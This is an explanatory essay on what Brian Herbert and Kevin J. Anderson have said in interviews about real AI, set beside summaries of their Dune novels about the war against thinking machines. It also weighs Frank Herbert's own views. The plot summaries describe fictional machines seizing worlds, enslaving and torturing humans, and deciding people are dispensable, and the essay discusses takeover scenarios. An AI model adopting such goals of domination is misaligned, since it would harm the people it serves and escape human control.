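# What Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson have said about real AI and their Butlerian Jihad novels

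## What is the Butlerian Jihad, and what did Herbert and Anderson make of it?

*Dune* is a series of science fiction novels that the American writer Frank Herbert began in 1965. It is set more than twenty thousand years from now, in an interstellar empire without computers. Some ten thousand years before the first novel opens, humans went to war against their thinking machines (the series' name for computers and robots that do the work of a human mind), destroyed them, and made building new ones a capital crime. People in the novels call this war the Butlerian Jihad, or the Great Revolt.

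For the characters of *Dune*, the war is about as remote as the first farming villages are for a reader today. It survives mostly as a rule, "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind", and in the odd professions that grew up around that rule, such as the Mentats, who train their minds to do a computer's work. Frank Herbert mentioned the war several times over six novels but never told its story, and he left its causes and course mostly open when he died in 1986. Dune Novels' *The Butlerian Jihad*, a page on the series' official site, describes the war as a tale that readers had seen "only in tantalizing hints and clues".

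His son Brian Herbert and the novelist Kevin J. Anderson wrote the missing story of the war in their trilogy Legends of Dune (*The Butlerian Jihad*, 2002; *The Machine Crusade*, 2003; *The Battle of Corrin*, 2004). A later trilogy, Great Schools of Dune (2012 to 2016), covers what the winners did after the war. Because humans lose control of artificial intelligence in these books, real AI sometimes comes up in interviews with the two men, and they say different things about it. This is partly because the novels contain several warnings, and someone can believe one without taking the rest seriously.

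### The two authors

Brian Herbert has a degree in sociology from the University of California, Berkeley. According to the speaker's note for *The Final Conclusion of the Dune Series*, a talk he and Anderson gave at Microsoft, he worked various jobs before he took up writing at thirty. Anderson remembers him as a full-time insurance agent when they began to collaborate. Herbert spent five years on *Dreamer of Dune* (2003), his biography of his father, and he compiled a 600-page concordance to his father's Dune books before writing in the series himself. Readers therefore tend to ask him what Frank Herbert meant. Most of the questions in the Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Brian Herbert* (2018) are of this kind, so some of his answers are hard to use as evidence of his own opinions.

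Claire White reported in *A Conversation With Kevin J. Anderson* (2003) that Anderson had studied physics and astronomy, then spent twelve years writing and editing technical documents at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a large research centre in California. He told her that the site had the largest lasers in the world and "the world's first supercomputer banks", and that he edited research papers by day and turned what he had learned into stories in the evenings. So he worked near large computers for years but didn't build them. His own list of the college courses he concentrated on also includes history and sociology, so the contrast between a sociologist and a physicist is a little too simple.

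The partnership began in January 1997, when Anderson, who had read everything Frank Herbert published, wrote to Brian Herbert to propose a new Dune novel. Brian Herbert had already turned away other writers, and he waited about a month to answer. Their first three books covered the decades just before *Dune*. In an interview that January Magazine dates to January 2000, Linda Richards asked them about the seventh Dune novel that Frank Herbert had left unwritten, and Anderson replied that another story had to come first. He said they had talked to fans and to each other, and they thought the war against the thinking machines was the next big story to tell. Brian Herbert added that the theme was timely.

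Their account of how they share the work hardly changed between 2000 and 2018. When Richards asked whether each of them wrote a separate storyline, Herbert answered "Exactly." Anderson said they brainstormed for whole weekends, once or twice a year, until they both had the same book in their heads. Then they wrote apart, exchanged disks and rewrote each other's work. *House Atreides*, their first novel together, went through ten or eleven drafts. In August 2009, Anderson told the website SciFiChick.com (*Kevin J. Anderson Interview*, 2009) that they write an outline and then each take half the chapters, according to their interests and skills. In August 2018, Herbert told John Grayshaw, who was interviewing him for the Science Fiction Book Club, that Anderson tends to draft the more scientific scenes, while he himself drafts the more philosophical storylines, such as those about the Bene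 Gesserit, an order of women with highly trained powers of mind and body.

Readers can't credit the robots to Anderson and the moral to Herbert, because both men rewrote the text. Anderson told Richards that since they work on computer files, neither of them gets to see who changed what. If they can't tell, a reader can't either, so only their interview answers can be attributed to one man or the other.

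The interviews were also meant to sell books, so they were unlikely to include long arguments about computing. Those of 2000, 2003 and 2009 all came within months of a new Dune novel. Publishers Weekly's review of *Dune: The Machine Crusade*, the middle volume about the war, mentions a $250,000 marketing campaign that included advertisements in publications for American military personnel.

### How the machines take over

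In Legends of Dune, the machines are not villains at first. *The Butlerian Jihad* opens with a short history of the takeover, narrated ten thousand years later by Princess Irulan, a character from Frank Herbert's novels. This prologue, which the bookseller Powell's carries, is the best place to check the order of events.

The trouble begins when the humans of the Old Empire, who have spread across the stars, grow comfortable and lose their ambition. They let efficient machines do the everyday work, and they gradually stop thinking and dreaming. Nothing in Irulan's account suggests that the machines at this stage want to be anything but servants.

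Then a man who calls himself Tlaloc tries to rouse people. The crowds ignore him, but he attracts a few misfits who decide they could run the empire better than its foolish rulers. They take the names of gods and heroes, their number grows to twenty, and after their victory they call themselves the Titans. To take over the empire, Barbarossa, the group's programmer, gives the AI brains of its machine servants certain human characteristics, "including the ambition to conquer", which turns them into an army. In this version, a human deliberately gives the machines the drive to dominate, to use against other humans, rather than it arising by accident as they grow more intelligent.

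The British publisher Hachette describes the same event more plainly in its summary of *The Butlerian Jihad*, saying that ambitious men and women used powerful computers to seize the heart of the Old Empire. The summary starts with that conquest, so the prologue is the source for the long idleness that made it so easy.

The Titans rule for a century. Tlaloc dies in an accident within ten years, and his successor Agamemnon, unwilling to grow old, has surgeons move his brain into a canister that fits different mechanical bodies. The other Titans do the same, one by one. The novels call these hybrids cymeks, which look like machines but still have human minds. The Titans keep order with increasingly sophisticated computers and robots.

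The Titan Xerxes, a hedonist, then loses the whole empire by giving his AI network too much access so that he has more time for his pleasures. The network seizes his planet and then others, faster than the Titans can warn one another, and takes the name Omnius. The Old Empire had made the same mistake, and it is ironic that a Titan repeats it, since Tlaloc's movement began as a protest against people who had sunk into this kind of ease. Irulan's prologue does not explain why the network wants to rule, though the obvious guess is that Barbarossa's programming is the cause.

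Omnius rules the Synchronized Worlds for a thousand years. The Titans become its reluctant servants and most humans its slaves, with a few trusted ones as overseers. According to Hachette's summary, by the time the main story opens, Omnius has lost patience with human disobedience and decided that it can do without people. A League of Nobles keeps some planets free on the edge of Omnius's territory, but Herbert and Anderson do not make the free humans especially admirable. The lords of the planet Poritrin also keep human slaves and put down their revolts.

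The war starts after the robot Erasmus kills a small boy. Erasmus, whose mind is independent of Omnius, studies human beings by experiment, often by torture and vivisection. His captive Serena Butler, the daughter of the League's viceroy, gives birth to a son. Erasmus finds that the baby distracts her and kills him in front of her. Publishers Weekly dates the holy war from the killing, and Dune Novels attributes it to Serena's "passionate grief". Slaves on Earth rise under Iblis Ginjo, one of the machines' own overseers, and Serena becomes the priestess of the cause. The people who abolish thinking machines act out of grief and rage after centuries of slavery, far more than out of any theory of what computers do to the mind.

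They also fight without much restraint. They win their first victory by destroying Earth and its copy of Omnius with atomic weapons. Almost a century later, human fleets burn every machine world except one, and billions of people die, including all the human captives on those planets. The last stronghold, Corrin, falls about twenty years later.

### The Butlerians

*The Battle of Corrin* introduces the next problem before the victory over the machines. Rayna Butler, a young relative of Serena's, survives a plague that the machines have spread and begins to smash anything that resembles a thinking machine, including harmless devices and medical equipment that the sick need. A cult gathers around her, and the novel credits this zealot with the commandment against machines in the likeness of a human mind, which readers had known since 1965.

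Great Schools of Dune turns to Rayna's followers, the Butlerians, 83 years after Corrin. No machine army remains, and the threat to ordinary people now comes from a mass movement led by Manford Torondo, who lost his legs in the explosion that killed Rayna. Kirkus Reviews' review of the first volume, *Sisterhood of Dune*, describes the Butlerians as anti-technology fanatics whom even the emperor fears, and who are ready to begin a crusade against all scientific progress. Its review of the second, *Mentats of Dune*, calls the ban on thinking machines "not-unreasonable" but objects that the Butlerians have turned it into a hatred of all technology while relying on technology themselves.

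Herbert and Anderson's own fiction supports that reviewer's judgment. In *Dune: Red Plague* (2016), a short story written to accompany the last novel of the trilogy, an old and curable plague breaks out on Walgis, a planet whose people have taken the Butlerian pledge to give up technology. Dr. Rohan Zim and his colleagues prepare a hundred thousand doses of medicine, and the shipping magnate Josef Venport lends them a ship. Torondo is waiting in orbit with a fleet of warships. With tens of thousands of his followers already dead, he tells the sick that they are strong enough without medicine, announces that they are saved, and orders his crews to fire on the doctors.

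Venport connects the two trilogies when he says the Butlerians will destroy the future "as surely as any army of thinking machines ever could". It would be a mistake to treat him as speaking directly for Herbert and Anderson, because they have not made him a good man. He has cut off trade with every planet that took the pledge. His adviser has to talk him into sending the vaccines, partly by arguing that they will be good for business, and after the attack he wants to crush the Butlerians at any cost. The adviser, who has the last word, fears that the Butlerians will win. In *Dune*, set ten thousand years later, the ban, at least, is still in force.

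The novels don't present the machines as innocent either, and the Butlerians are sometimes right to suspect that respectable institutions are hiding forbidden machines. The head of the Mentat school, whose students learn to think as efficiently as computers, secretly keeps the brain of Erasmus, the robot that murdered Serena's child, in his office. The leaders of the Sisterhood, the future Bene Gesserit, hide computers that they use to manage their breeding records.

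### Four dangers

Across the two trilogies, the plot moves through four dangers, each leading to the next. Idle people are easy to conquer, the conquerors' machines then take power, and the machines' cruelty produces the zealots.

1. Idle dependence. People hand over so much of their work that they lose the habit of thinking. The machines need not do anything wrong for this to happen, or want anything.
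2. People who use machines to rule other people, as the Titans do. Here the ambition is human, and the machines are weapons.
3. Machines that rule for themselves. This is Omnius, and it is what most people have in mind when they ask whether computers will take over.
4. Fanatical rejection of technology, in which a ban on thinking machines grows until it covers vaccines.

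## What did they say about real computers while writing the war?

Both men mentioned real computers only in passing in these years, usually when answering a question about something else. Brian Herbert did so first, while he and Anderson were promoting *House Atreides*, published in autumn 1999. January Magazine dates its interview to January 2000, but it probably took place before the new year, because Anderson mentions a book due "next October", meaning October 2000.

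When Linda Richards, the interviewer, asked about the seventh Dune novel, Anderson said the next story would be the Butlerian Jihad. Herbert added, "Isn't that timely, also? Machines against humans? Artificial intelligence we're concerned about now." Anderson then went back to the seventh novel, and Richards did not return to the point. Herbert didn't explain who "we" were or what he thought AI might do. He may have been worried himself, or he may only have noticed that other people were. But he had already connected the ancient war with present-day AI almost three years before the first novel about the war appeared.

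Earlier in the same conversation, Herbert named two messages that he and Anderson put beneath the adventure: governments can't be trusted, and leaders lie. He was describing *House Atreides*, which is not about the machine war, so it means little that he didn't mention AI.

Anderson also talked that day about technology going wrong, but his examples came from ecology and involved rivers and ocean currents. He said that people in the 1950s thought science could do everything, and he praised *Dune* as one of the first books to make readers see that a grand project has consequences. If you dam rivers to irrigate a desert, for example, you take the water from someone else.

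### Would computers take over?

Anderson said far more about computers in his interview with White, which the website Writers Write published in October 2003. When they spoke, he was a day away from finishing his work on *The Battle of Corrin*, the last book about the war.

AI came up because they were discussing how well *Dune* had lasted. Anderson thought that writers such as Isaac Asimov had relied on clever technology, like computers the size of planets, which now seemed quaint, while Frank Herbert had written about politics, economics and religious fanaticism. Parts of *Dune* struck him as uncomfortably close to the news. Spice, the drug that the novels' starships depend on, reminded him of oil, and the American invasion of Iraq reminded him of the emperor going to fight the Fremen, the desert people. White suggested thinking machines as another example, but Anderson disagreed. He said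 it was a realistic fear in the sixties that computers would become super powerful and enslave people, but he doubted that anybody still worried "that their Apple Macintosh is going to take over the world".

This is a doubtful account of the public mood, since his co-author had said four years earlier that people were concerned about AI. The Macintosh is also an easy example to choose, because Omnius is a network that runs whole planets, not a home computer.

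Anderson didn't explain why the fear would have been realistic in the 1960s but out of date by 2003, when computers had become much more powerful. He had just told White that they now exceeded anything Asimov had imagined. That was fair about speed, but Asimov also imagined robots that could reason and hold a conversation, and nobody had built one by 2003. The big change was that millions of people had a computer on their desk and had found it harmless. Their experience was decent evidence about the computers they owned, but weak evidence about more capable ones that nobody had built yet.

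White then asked Anderson whether he rejected the scenario in which AI is dangerous. Anderson answered that computers weren't going to take over, and that people would "synthesize" themselves with technology instead. He said there would be no giant robots with bullwhips and asked what a robot would want a human to do anyway, adding, "I don't understand."

This is an odd question from a man who had spent years writing about robots with human slaves. In PaperBackSwap's book description, *Dune The Butlerian Jihad*, the heroine, Serena Butler, dreams of freeing those slaves. The novels contain some answers. The robot Erasmus wants captives to experiment on. Omnius wants order, according to a passage from the first novel reprinted by Worlds Without End. The ambition behind the conquest comes from a human programmer, so a robot in these books may want whatever somebody has built it to want.

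By the time the main story opens, though, Omnius has reached a view similar to Anderson's and decided that it can do without people. Anderson meant his question to be reassuring, but the novels show why it isn't. A machine that doesn't need human labor has no reason to keep people alive if they are in its way, even if it also has no reason to whip them. In *The Battle of Corrin*, which he was finishing at the time, the machines spread a plague.

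Anderson's answer also covers only one of the trilogy's dangers, machines ruling for themselves. White didn't ask about people who use machines to rule others, as the Titans do, and Anderson didn't bring them up.

### A Palm Pilot in the head

Anderson instead expected "an augmented memory chip that you could plug into your head", so that you would no longer have to look everything up and remember it. He said people already carried Palm Pilots, the pocket electronic organisers of the time, and asked why they shouldn't implant one and get at the contents instantly.

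Anderson put no date on his forecast ("insert however many years it's going to take"), so nobody can call it wrong yet. He thought people would line up "from here to Antarctica" for more memory because the chip would be convenient. But smartphones, which replaced the Palm Pilot, already offer most of that convenience without surgery, and their owners can ask an AI assistant a question instead of looking up the answer. Brain implants exist, but doctors use them mainly to treat illness and disability, such as the tremor of Parkinson's disease.

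A bigger problem with the forecast as an answer to White's question is that Anderson offered merging with computers as the alternative to a takeover, when both could happen. Even if memory chips helped people remember more, some other computer could still become powerful enough to be dangerous. If the chips were connected to a network, they might even make a takeover easier.

The novels portray merging with machines much less favorably. Their human-machine hybrids are the cymeks, which Dune Novels' promotional page for the second volume, *The Machine Crusade*, calls "fearsome". A person with a memory chip is very different from a cymek, and the chip has more in common with the comforts of the Old Empire. Anderson presented not having to remember things as a plain benefit. The Mentats, whose origins he told White the trilogy would explain, rely on their own memories instead.

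He wasn't being hypocritical, because a novelist can use a fear without sharing it, and he had openly told White that he thought this fear belonged to the sixties.

### Who would ban it?

White brought up *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine*, in which the Federation has outlawed the genetic enhancement of intelligence. Anderson replied that enhancement was already under way, and mentioned wearable computers and sensor gloves for virtual reality games. He said you couldn't just pass a law against it, because too many people would want it.

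The argument seems to be that enhancement comes in small, pleasant steps, so there is never an obvious moment to forbid it. This is more convincing for gadgets than for implants. Anyone can buy an organiser in a shop, but an implant requires a surgeon and a hospital, which governments already regulate. Strong demand doesn't make a law impossible either. Many people want illegal drugs, and the laws against them still have some effect.

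Anderson allowed one exception, "some fanatical religious crisis" in which people burned their technology and went back to churning butter. White thought this could happen. Anderson couldn't see how a logical person would want it, or why anyone would willingly give up satellite television and DVD players. He could imagine it happening only by force, if a fanatical Muslim group ordered people to bury their television sets or face execution. He thought even that wouldn't last, and said people in Afghanistan had dug up their sets within two days of the Taliban's defeat and watched Pepsi commercials.

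Of his remarks to White, this one fits the trilogy best, because the ban on thinking machines comes out of a religious war. Publishers Weekly's review of *Dune: The Machine Crusade* calls it a "bloody Holy War".

But unlike Anderson's imaginary zealots, the characters in the novels have endured a thousand years of slavery under thinking machines, and a logical person might want to be rid of the machines after that. The fictional ban also lasts ten thousand years, whereas the Afghan one, by his account, collapsed as soon as its enforcers left. If he was right about real people, something besides fanaticism must explain the ban in *Dune*, most obviously the memory of what the machines did.

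Near the end of the interview, White asked Anderson what in the scientific and political news fired his mind, and they came to President Bush's refusal to fund stem cell research. White noted that the research was still legal. Anderson called the refusal "dumb thinking" because researchers elsewhere would carry on, and Japan would do the work first and get the patents. People now make a similar argument against restricting AI in one country, but Anderson was talking about public funding for stem cell research, not a ban.

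He linked the stem cell dispute to their earlier exchange about Luddites. He thought that in both cases people were obstructing a technology they didn't understand. When White asked, half-jokingly, whether the Star Wars film *Attack of the Clones* was to blame for the alarm, he said it might give uneducated people the wrong impression but wouldn't frighten any expert on cloning. He didn't say whether the same was true of novels about robots, though it's hard to see why they would be different.

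### The launch publicity

The advertising for Legends of Dune focused on the story. The Dune Novels website describes the first volume, *Dune: The Butlerian Jihad*, as the chapter of the saga that readers had "most eagerly anticipated", in which humans free themselves from their "machine masters". The book's page on Herbert's own website uses much the same text, adds the book's sales record and an audiobook award, and doesn't mention real technology. This is promotional copy, so a phrase like "machine masters" isn't evidence of what either man thought of computers.

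Interviewers often asked what right the two had to continue the series. Anderson told White that hostile fans had posted sixty one-star reviews of *House Atreides* on Amazon before it was published. The two usually defended themselves by saying they were working from Frank Herbert's notes. In *The Alleged "Dune 7 Notes"*, D Pope (2010), a sceptical fan, collected their statements about those notes, including several from 2002 to 2004. In one from June 2002, Anderson explains the choice to write about the war by saying that no other story fascinated Dune fans as much. Pope copied only what was relevant to the notes, so we can't tell from the collection whether AI came up in the same interviews.

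Neither of two Publishers Weekly pieces from this period mentions AI. In a July 2002 profile, Anderson said he wanted readers to be inside his universe, "surviving the adventure along with the characters". In February 2003, the magazine interviewed Herbert about the biography of his father (Publishers Weekly, 2003). He recalled Frank Herbert's advice to entertain first and layer any messages underneath, because preaching puts readers to sleep. A writer who follows that advice is unlikely to lecture readers about computers, whatever he thinks of them.

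Herbert came closest to one in November 2003. For *Brian Herbert interview questions*, a fan called Inoculator9 (2003) gathered questions on a Dune forum and passed them on through Herbert's nephew, Byron Merritt. One was whether Herbert had taken the fierce criticism of the new novels into account while writing.

Herbert replied that some of it was unfair, especially the suggestion that he and Anderson had taken their ideas from the *Terminator* films. He said his father had written about the dangers of artificial intelligence in *Dune* long before those films. Anderson had similarly told White that the director James Cameron had used a lot of material from the Dune books. Herbert added that a novel about the Butlerian Jihad had to be about huge computer systems and robots, and about people freeing themselves from their control. He said he and Anderson were asking what it means to be human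 when machines try to take that away, and were also addressing what he called a myth, that thinking machines will make our lives easier.

Herbert was defending the novels here, and he didn't mention real computers or make any predictions. But the myth he described is the one that brought down the Old Empire. The month before, Writers Write had published Anderson's hopes for a chip that would remember things for people.

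## What have they said since, and about modern AI?

Herbert and Anderson finished the war trilogy in 2004 but kept writing Dune novels. In 2006 they launched *Hunters of Dune*, the first half of the ending Frank Herbert left unwritten, at Mysterious Galaxy, a bookshop in California. In the transcript of that event, Adventures in SciFi Publishing's *An Interview with Kevin J. Anderson and Brian Herbert* (2008), the Butlerian Jihad comes up only as a plotting problem. Brian Herbert said fans already knew from the appendix to *Dune* how the story had to end, so he and Anderson had to make the path there interesting.

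He also told the audience that the two of them had got up at half past one the previous morning to give sixteen television interviews in a row. Few people transcribe interviews like those, so the written record holds only a small part of what the two men have said in public. Either of them could have talked about AI that morning without anyone writing it down.

Herbert and Anderson appeared at Microsoft for *Sandworms of Dune*, the second of the two novels that end the story. Omnius and Erasmus return in these novels, so the audience might naturally have asked about real computers. Microsoft's announcement of the event mentions the collaboration and the characters' fight for the survival of the human species, but it doesn't report what the audience asked.

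### The issues they named, 2009 to 2016

In August 2009, while Herbert was promoting *The Winds of Dune*, the television channel AMC asked him why he and Anderson had gone back to write prequels. He recalled that when they started working together, Anderson wanted to finish the series and he himself "wanted to do The Butlerian Jihad", but they settled on something else (Neuman, 2009, *Winds of Dune Author Brian Herbert on Flipping the Myth of Jihad*).

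This adds a little to Anderson's earlier explanation that the war was the story fans most wanted. Herbert seems to have wanted to write it from the beginning. He didn't say why, and a novelist could have many reasons to write about a war with robots.

Neuman also asked whether the time was right for a new *Dune* film, since the plot so closely paralleled events in the Middle East. "Absolutely," Herbert said. He praised his father's "predictive qualities" and said Frank Herbert had lived so far in the future that "he could just see how things came out". Neuman had asked about the Middle East, so Herbert's not mentioning AI isn't evidence of his views on it. The jihad in the interview's title is the holy war that Paul Atreides, the hero of *Dune*, sets off, not the war against the machines. Herbert discussed it as a lesson about charismatic leaders, citing Hitler and bin Laden.

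Critical Blast's *Brian Herbert*, an interview from the same year, asked him a more open question. It quoted the line from *Dune* that whoever can destroy a thing controls it, and asked if he saw any current parallels. Herbert named oil. He said that if someone can destroy a supply we depend on, "we've got major troubles", and that he was glad to hear about cars that used very little fuel. The same reasoning applies to computers, since people who can't manage without them are vulnerable to anyone who can switch them off, but Herbert didn't draw that parallel. The interviewer had asked about Omnius and Erasmus a few questions earlier, and Herbert had treated that as a question about plot, explaining that he and Anderson had always planned to bring the two machines back.

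David Weiner asked the most open question in 2015, while preparing a magazine feature for the fiftieth anniversary of *Dune*. He asked which contemporary issues Herbert thought his own Dune books reflected. In *Reflections on Arrakis* (Weiner, 2024), Herbert lists four: finite resources such as oil and water, politicians who lie, religions that squabble when they should look for common ground, and the likelihood that women would make better leaders than men. AI isn't among them, even though three of his Dune books are about a war with thinking machines.

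Weiner had asked only for "some" of the issues, so the omission doesn't prove that Herbert thought AI unimportant, but it does suggest that AI wasn't the first thing he thought of in 2015. When Weiner asked about favorite characters, Herbert said that Erasmus, "the robot who wants to be human", stood out among those he and Anderson had invented. Thinking machines must have interested him, then, but he seems to have enjoyed Erasmus as a character. He also described his own novel *Ocean*, in which humanity is attacked not by machines but by sea creatures that have had enough of pollution.

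Anderson made his clearest connection between the Great Schools trilogy and the real world a year later, when its last volume came out. He told The Verge, in *The authors of Navigators of Dune on building an epic, lasting world*, that the trilogy dealt with fundamental issues facing the world, particularly "the vicious war between reason and fanaticism". In the novels, the Butlerians represent the danger of fanaticism. Anderson didn't say which real fanatics he had in mind, and Herbert's remarks in the article are about other things.

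The remark is consistent with Anderson's 2003 comment that he could imagine people giving up their technology only under religious compulsion. Both times, he was worried about the people who would smash the machines, though that doesn't make him an AI enthusiast. His description of the second trilogy also counts against assuming that both authors wrote these novels mainly to warn people about computers.

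### "Beware of thinking machines"

Brian Herbert gave his plainest warning about thinking machines in August 2018, and attributed it to his father. He was answering questions from members of the Science Fiction Book Club, one of whom, Seth A. Milman, asked what message Frank Herbert wanted the series to convey to readers of the 1960s about modern society and the future of humanity. Herbert replied that some of the big messages were not to trust political leaders, to care for the environment, and to "beware of thinking machines".

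He then expanded on two of the three. He said that people should especially distrust charismatic leaders, and that caring for the environment included not using up oil and water. He added nothing about the machines. Three words are too few to tell which of the dangers in his novels he had in mind, and each would call for different precautions.

In the later novels, other characters keep bringing the swordsman Duncan Idaho back as a ghola, a copy grown from a dead person's cells. Milman saw this as technology overused for political gain, and next asked whether Frank Herbert would issue the same warning today. Brian Herbert was sure that his father "would be issuing the same warnings, and more".

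He had listed thinking machines just before, so "the same warnings" probably included them. If so, this is the closest he came in that interview to calling them a current danger. But Milman had asked about resurrection, and the example Herbert developed was the violence of men. With the Me Too movement under way, he said, a warning about that would be "timely", a word he had used in 1999 for the war against the machines.

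Two other members asked him questions that touched on technology. Alexandra Brown asked whether he had based the saga's ending on Frank Herbert's ideas or let it develop with the technological advances of the time. Herbert said that the last two novels came from about thirty pages of his father's notes, but he didn't discuss the advances. Kevin Kuhn asked about a fan theory that the *Terminator* films derive from the Butlerian Jihad. Herbert hadn't heard the theory but had noticed the resemblance himself, and he pointed out that *Dune* came first. He had made the same point at more length in 2003.

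Later in the interview, John Grayshaw asked why *Dune* had lasted so long. Herbert replied that it was a science fiction novel that didn't depend on anything scientific, and that the story was ultimately about "people and human potential, not about science or machines".

This answer is compatible with the one that lists thinking machines as one of three big messages, because the machines are gone long before *Dune* opens. A warning can explain why a fictional world is the way it is without being the story's subject. Still, Grayshaw's question gave Herbert a good opportunity in 2018 to present *Dune* as a book about AI, and he said something close to the opposite.

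### A book that fits every headline

In the summer of 2022, Herbert and Anderson were promoting the second volume of their graphic novel of *Dune*. In Looper's *Writers Brian Herbert And Kevin J. Anderson Discuss The Enduring Legacy*, the interviewer asked how the political themes of the series translated to the present. Herbert talked about charismatic leaders and declined to name any living ones. Anderson talked about climate change and a report he had seen that people had sold the Colorado River's water three times over. Neither mentioned AI, which is unsurprising because the question was about politics and the book they were promoting retells the original novel, which has no computers in it.

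Machines came up once in the conversation, when Herbert gave the Mentats, who are "like human computers", as one example of his father's belief in human potential.

Anderson then said, more generally, that when you read *Dune*, it seems to be about whatever news story you have just watched. When you read it again five years later, he said, it seems just as relevant to a different story in a completely different way. He said this had happened to him five or six times, and the book always seemed "written to match today's headlines".

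Anderson meant this as praise, but it also weakens any claim that *Dune* predicted a particular event. In 2003 the novel reminded him of the invasion of Iraq, and in 2022 it reminded him of a river in the American Southwest. If the same novel fits both, much of the match comes from the reader. A prediction has to be definite enough that it could have turned out wrong. Anderson's remark is therefore hard to reconcile with Brian Herbert's 2009 claim that his father could see how things would turn out. A simpler explanation is that Frank Herbert wrote about scarce resources, ambitious leaders and the crowds who follow them, all of which are always in the news.

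The same caution applies to AI. Chatbots made headlines a few months after this interview, and people began to find them in *Dune* too, as Anderson's experience would lead you to expect. So the resemblance is poor evidence that Frank Herbert foresaw today's AI. It isn't evidence against his warning either, since a warning can be good advice without predicting what will happen.

### Since ChatGPT

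Neither Brian Herbert nor Kevin J. Anderson is known to have commented on two questions that ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released at the end of November 2022, raised for them. One is whether such systems might become dangerous to humanity, as the machines in their novels do. The other is what happens to novelists when software can write stories, quite possibly after its makers have trained it on those novelists' books.

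Journalists have connected *Dune* to modern AI without Brian Herbert or Anderson. In March 2024, when the film *Dune: Part Two* was in cinemas, Fortune published *What the AI revolt in the 'Dune' universe warns us about today* (Jones, 2024), which said the warning in *Dune* resembled current worries about AI. Its examples were a new video generator from OpenAI, Google's trouble with its image generator, and fake pictures of Donald Trump with Black supporters. The "Herbert" in the article is Frank, and it quotes neither his son nor Anderson. Weiner's interview with Brian Herbert went online the month before, but Herbert gave his answers in 2015, so the online date could mislead readers into taking them for his view of the world after ChatGPT.

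Anderson has been easier to find since 2022, usually talking about his own work. He has twice been a guest on a podcast about technology and the future. The first episode, The Futurists' *The Universe of Dune*, is from early 2022, before ChatGPT. The second is from August 2023. Solis, in *The Futurists*, summarizes it as a discussion of how technology had changed Anderson's connection with his readers, including his Kickstarter campaigns, and of his novels about a zombie detective. It would be surprising if AI didn't come up on such a show in the summer of 2023, but the summary is too short to show whether it did or what Anderson said about it.

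Anderson would be a good person to ask about AI and writers because he has published more than 190 books, co-founded a publishing house, and runs a graduate program in publishing. In December 2024, Westword's *First Season of Dune* described how he writes by talking into a digital recorder while he hikes in the Colorado mountains. He said much the same to The Colorado Sun in a later interview about his horror novel *Nether Station*, and his advice to anyone with writer's block was "Get over it and do your job." He was answering a standard interview question, not criticizing people who let a chatbot write for them.

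Anderson's own pages don't help much. In *Ask the Author*, on the book site Goodreads, he has answered 43 questions from readers, and the first twenty displayed are about things like sequels, reading order and how much sex there is in his novels. On his blog, Anderson (2011), in *Library Journal starred review for SISTERHOOD OF DUNE*, shared a favorable review of the novel without comment. The newest posts listed on the blog seem to date from 2018. He also writes for paying supporters on Patreon and teaches at writing seminars, and he may well have discussed AI there.

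The publicity for *Dune: Prophecy* produced a strong statement about real AI from one of its actors, Olivia Williams, rather than from Herbert or Anderson. The series, which began in 2024, draws on their novel *Sisterhood of Dune*, and Anderson is a co-producer. GamesRadar+ likened the machine war in its prologue to the future in *Terminator*, the comparison that had annoyed Herbert in 2003. At a press conference, Williams, who plays Tula Harkonnen, complained of a "lawlessness that's astounding". According to Popverse's *Lawlessness that's astounding*, she explained that special effects work required the actors to give their data to large, unknown companies, which could sell it and reuse their voices and likenesses. Her complaint was about who controls performers' work, not about machines ruling the world.

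By 2026 the phrase "Butlerian Jihad" had entered the political argument over AI. In April, police arrested a 20-year-old man after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *The Butlerian Jihad Has Begun* (McBryde, 2026) cites a Guardian article reporting that the man's username on the chat service Discord was "Butlerian Jihadist". In June, Villar (2026) applied the idea to current technology in *Dune’s Butlerian Jihad and the future of AI*. In October, Pethokoukis (2026) complained in *Less ‘Dune,’ more ‘Foundation’* that people who expect disaster from AI had taken their storyline from Frank Herbert. No response from Brian Herbert or Anderson to the attack or to this use of the phrase has come to light.

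## Does the warning match what Frank Herbert wrote?

In 2018, Brian Herbert listed "beware of thinking machines" as part of his father's message. He was roughly half right. Frank Herbert did write about the harm that comes from letting machines do your thinking, but in his books the people who own the machines usually do the harm.

Gwern's *Dune notes*, a long web page on the series, collects many of the relevant passages. The best known comes early in *Dune*, when the Bene Gesserit Reverend Mother Gaius Helen Mohiam tests the young Paul Atreides. She tells him that people once let machines think for them, expecting this to make them freer, but that this let "other men with machines" enslave them.

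In Mohiam's account, people first give something up voluntarily, and then other people take advantage of it. This could happen even if machines had no desires and did exactly what their owners told them to do. In a machine revolt, by contrast, the owners lose control as well.

Mohiam also tells Paul that the Great Revolt "took away a crutch" and forced human minds to develop, and that schools then arose to train human talents. So she thinks depending on machines had been bad for people's minds, regardless of what their rulers did to them. She isn't neutral, since her order is one of those schools.

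*God Emperor of Dune* (1981), the fourth novel, is set thousands of years later. Its emperor, Leto II, carries the memories of his ancestors, and he says the war targeted "a machine-attitude as much as the machines". In his account too, humans had set the machines to usurp their sense of beauty and the selfhood from which they make "living judgments".

Leto doesn't define a machine-attitude, but another passage in Gwern's collection suggests what it might be, and that people can have it without owning a computer. The passage describes a man whose gods are "Routine and Records" and who prefers "statistics to individuals", even though he agrees that nobody should build a machine like a human mind.

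These remarks are all by or about characters, and Frank Herbert may not have agreed with them. When Paul Turner of the magazine Vertex asked him in October 1973 what caused him to write *Dune*, he talked about messiahs and the ecology of sand dunes. Nothing in that interview, which *The Prelude to Dune Trilogy* reproduces, suggests that he was thinking about machines when he began. Popular Science's *‘Dune’ tried to warn us against AI* suggests, despite its title, that he may have used the war mainly to keep computers out of a story about power. That seems plausible, though a plot device can also express something its author believes.

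### Frank Herbert on real computers

The beginner's guide to home computers that Frank Herbert co-wrote is better evidence of what he believed. *Without Me You're Nothing* (Herbert and Barnard, 1980) tells new owners to speak sternly to the machine before first using it, and the book's title is part of the insult it recommends.

They dismissed the idea that computer intelligence would one day defeat human intelligence. "That makes good science fiction drama, but it ain't gonna happen," they wrote. They argued that a computer has no will or emotions to make it act, and that each of its switches has only two connections, while the equivalent part of a brain can have as many as 300,000. This was a weak argument about future machines, because a program can simulate units with thousands of connections each, as today's neural networks do. But the passage leaves little doubt about Frank Herbert's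 opinion in 1980.

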